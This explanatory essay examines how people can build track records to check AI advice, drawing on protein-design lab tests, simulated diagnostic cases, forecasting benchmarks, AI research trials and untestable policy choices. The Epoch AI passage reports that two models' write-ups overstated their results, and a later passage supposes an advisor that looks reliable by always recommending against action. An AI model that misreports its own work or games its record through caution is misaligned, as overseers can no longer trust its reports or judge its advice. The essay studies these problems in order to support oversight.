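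### Proteins tested in a laboratory

Laboratory tests are among the faster ways to learn whether an AI's advice was correct. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. One of them, GPT-6.2, designed minibinders. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) describes these as very small proteins built to bind to a chosen spot on a larger one. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The company Onava made 322 of the designs and found that 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets.

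Someone relying on a single untested design would have been wrong about nine times out of ten. A laboratory can instead make a batch of designs and keep the ones that bind. At a success rate of 10.9%, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one binder. The failures use up time and money, but nobody has to act on them. Advice that is usually wrong can therefore be valuable if the test is reliable and costs little compared with what a success is worth.

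The average hides large differences between targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the successful designs bound to the protein IL-17A, 8 to VEGF-A, 5 to PD-L1, 3 to IL-7Rα and only 1 to TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number for each target, the success rate ranged from 28% to less than 2%. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about 7 designs for a 90% chance of finding one that binds to IL-17A, but nearly 150 for TrkA. The record gives a laboratory good reason to test a batch of designs on a sixth target, but the laboratory can't reliably estimate from it how many to test.

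The models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) bound to their target, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies. The article also compares the 10.9% success rate for new minibinders with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. Because success rates vary so much, the choice of targets may explain as much of that gap as the quality of the designs.

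A drug also has to do more than bind to its target. As oaoage points out, researchers would still have to test whether a protein avoids binding to other molecules, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. Some of those answers come only from trials in people, which take years, so researchers can learn quickly whether the AI's advice produced a binder but not whether it produced a cure.

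### Diagnoses that doctors had already established

Doctors may need hours or weeks to find out what is wrong with a patient. Researchers can avoid the wait by giving an AI system old cases in which doctors eventually reached a diagnosis. Microsoft did this with its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and published the results in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

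*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each starts with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file reveals findings only on request. If someone orders a test that the file does not mention, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was a mistake. Another model compares the diagnosis with the published one and accepts small differences that would leave treatment largely unchanged.

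MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a list of the most likely diagnoses and one who looks for evidence against the leading one. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without the panel, the same model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing thousands of dollars, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted swallowing it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis. A doctor could have checked this advice, because the diagnosis came with a question and a test that could confirm it.

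MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on the journal's cases. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that general physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Hospitals normally send the hardest cases to specialists or teams, who did not take part. The results therefore support consulting MAI-DxO over relying on a lone generalist, but provide little evidence about how it compares with a good hospital.

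The journal's cases all have established diagnoses, so they also leave out many of the patients a doctor sees. They cannot show how the system handles an illness that nobody ever identifies. None of the patients was healthy, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Such false diagnoses could outnumber the correct ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients have a serious disease, and the system recognizes it in 83% of them but also diagnoses it in 10% of the others. It would correctly diagnose about 42 patients and wrongly diagnose 95, so fewer than a third of its diagnoses of the disease would be correct.

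The final diagnosis is only part of the advice a doctor needs. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which language models identified the final diagnosis accurately but were worse at listing the diagnoses worth considering, which doctors need earlier, when they decide what to test for. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) summarizes another study, in which an OpenAI model's diagnosis of emergency patients was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Those percentages measure only the diagnosis, and Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), an article about the same study, quotes a warning that a model might get the top diagnosis right and still make unnecessary suggestions.

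Microsoft's simulation also did not establish whether patients would have ended up healthier, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. The company is now working with a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, on a study of real patients. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, patients who agree to take part will receive their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study should include a more realistic mix of patients, but where the system and the doctors disagree, someone will have to follow the patients until it becomes clear which was right.

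### Forecasts that take months or years

Researchers cannot avoid the delay so easily with forecasts. They can ask an AI system about past events, but it may have seen the outcomes in its training data or be able to find them online. A fair test on past events can use only those that happened after the training data end, and the system must have no access to later news. Otherwise, researchers have to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes.

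*ForecastBench*, a benchmark that Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how accurately AI systems and people predict events that have not happened yet. In the first results, expert forecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language model. Much more capable models have since replaced those tested, so these results are weak evidence about a current advisor. Any record that takes two years to collect will have the same limitation.

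The delay is longest for rare events, because each outcome reveals very little about who forecasts them well. The table compares a forecaster who always gives the correct probability with a rival who gives a different one, and shows how many independent questions it takes, on average, for the outcomes to favor the better forecaster by 100 to 1.

| Correct probability | Rival's forecast | Evidence per question (bits) | Questions needed | Years at 50 questions a year |
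|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.119 | 56 | 1 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.019 | 350 | 7 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0019 | 3,500 | 71 |

In the last two rows, the rival underestimates the risk by a factor of three, which could ruin an insurer or leave a country unprepared for an epidemic. But in almost every question, the event does not happen, as both forecasters expected, and the rival scores slightly better each time. The better forecaster takes the lead only when one of the rare events occurs.

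An overseer could try to save time by asking hundreds of questions at once about the next two years. The answers would all be known within two years, but one war or financial crisis can decide many of them together, so they would not be independent. If the outcomes have a correlation of only 0.05 with one another, the overseer could estimate how often such outcomes occur about as precisely from 350 questions as from 19 independent ones.

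A forecaster can earn trust on common, short-range events within about a year. For wars and epidemics, the overseer will usually have to extrapolate from its record on easier questions. That record is some evidence, since careful reasoning about base rates helps with both. But an AI system may predict next month's inflation well because it has seen hundreds of months of inflation figures, and it has no comparable data on wars between nuclear powers.

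### Research that experts have to judge

A scientific claim can take even longer to prove right or wrong, because other researchers first have to build on it. In mathematics, computer-checked proofs can remove most of that delay. In other fields, overseers who can't wait usually ask experts for their opinion or look for a measurement to use in place of the eventual answer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI models could invent a method of training AI systems that matched one people had recently developed. Two of the models had not seen the human method, so Epoch could measure their results against the improvement that method brought. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

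Both models' write-ups overstated their results. The measurement quickly revealed this, but only because people had already solved the problem and knew how large an improvement was possible. On an unsolved problem, an overseer could still measure a new method's improvement but would not know whether a much better method was possible.

Epoch also tested two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. These models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it. Tests like this are hard to reuse because later models may learn a published method in training. Testers then need another recent discovery that the models have not been trained on.

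In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from work that people had done but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work judged both results and rejected them.

Two rejections are weak evidence. If those researchers would have accepted half the work that such agents produce, they would still have rejected both results one time in four. Their verdict also doesn't establish whether the results were correct. People who have spent months on a question are well placed to spot a mistake, but they may be too attached to their own approach. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, would probably have rejected a paper that did without the ether.

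An expert's rejection is often easier to check than an acceptance, because the expert can point to a flaw that others can examine. An acceptance may mean only that the expert found nothing wrong. Like a persuaded judge's agreement, it becomes weaker evidence as agents get better at writing convincing papers.

For now, the two studies support giving agents engineering work whose results someone else will measure, but not accepting an agent's own account of what it has discovered.

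### Choices whose alternative nobody sees

Some advice can never be confirmed as right or wrong, however much time passes. For example, a government might accept a ceasefire on an AI system's recommendation, only for fighting to resume a year later. The advice may have been bad, or refusing might have led to a longer and bloodier war. The government cannot tell which, because it never sees what would have happened if it had refused.

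Seeing results only for the options an advisor recommended can make bad advice look good. If its recommendations succeed 60% of the time, but the options it rejected would have succeeded 70% of the time, the overseer would have done better to do the opposite of what it advised. An advisor can also avoid visible failures by being cautious. If it always recommends against launching new products, and the company always listens, none of those products will fail in public, and nobody will find out which would have succeeded.

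For decisions that come up often, an overseer can test the advice by ignoring it in some randomly chosen cases. An insurance company might follow an AI system's recommendations about settling lawsuits in a random half of its cases and its lawyers' usual practice in the other half. If the recommendations raise the rate of good outcomes from 50% to 60%, the company will need nearly 400 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few insurers would object to such an experiment, but a government facing one ceasefire can't run one because it has only a single case.

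Historical comparisons help a little. Scholars can count how many earlier ceasefires lasted. But governments that accepted ceasefires were probably in a different position from those that refused, so the difference in outcomes may have had little to do with that choice.

The government can learn more if it also asks the advisor to forecast what will happen under each option, as in the tests of decision-makers. The advisor might say that if the government accepts, the other side has an 80% chance of withdrawing its artillery within a month, and that if the government refuses, a neighboring country has a 30% chance of entering the war. The government can check only the forecast for the option it takes. If it accepts and the artillery stays where it is, it has some reason to doubt the advisor's understanding of the enemy, and it may still have time to change course. But even a perfect record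 on such forecasts wouldn't show that the advisor compared the options correctly, because it could predict the effects of accepting very well and still be badly wrong about refusing.

### How records go out of date or mislead

Even when answers come back quickly, the choice of which cases to follow up can distort the record. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a certain cancer. An AI system flags 90 patients, 72 of whom have it. If the hospital biopsies only the flagged patients, its records will show that the system was right 80% of the time. The 28 patients whose cancer the system missed go home, and appear in the records only if they return and somebody connects the two visits. The hospital could find such mistakes by also testing a random sample of the patients the system cleared, but that would mean biopsies for many healthy people.

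Companies also choose which results to announce. A published success rate may be accurate for the cases in the study even if an unpublished test on other cases went badly. An overseer who has enough cases can avoid this problem by keeping their own records.

A track record also applies only to the version of the AI system that was tested. Сизов reports that on Microsoft's hard cases, GPT-5 was right 78.9% of the time without MAI-DxO's panel of simulated doctors, while the newer GPT-5.5 was right 72% of the time. With the panel, GPT-5.5 scored almost 87%, about four points more than GPT-5 with the panel. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. A hospital that switched from GPT-5 alone to GPT-5.5 alone might therefore have expected better results on hard cases and got worse ones, while a hospital using MAI-DxO would have gained from the same change of model.

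How long a new version goes without its own track record depends on the feedback delay. Researchers can run a new model through 304 old medical cases before any doctor uses it, but they have to make sure it did not see the answers in training. A laboratory can test a fresh batch of proteins. Neither shortcut is available for two-year forecasts. If a company releases a new version every six months, the first results for one version arrive when its fourth successor comes out. The overseer therefore never has results for the newest version's two-year forecasts, and has to assume that whatever made its predecessors reliable survived the changes.

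The same version of an AI system can become less reliable when conditions change. Covid-19 pneumonia is one of the final diagnoses in Nori and colleagues' set of cases. An AI system with a perfect record in the summer of 2019 could not have named that disease, and its record would not have shown this because no patient had yet needed that diagnosis. Simulated patients also answer every question clearly and consistently, while real patients sometimes forget things, arrive unconscious or lie about how much they drink.

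Sometimes following advice changes the conditions that made it work. A few investors can follow an AI system's recommendations to buy shares without affecting prices. If millions follow them, prices will rise before most people can buy, and the returns earned when few people followed the recommendations will no longer be available.
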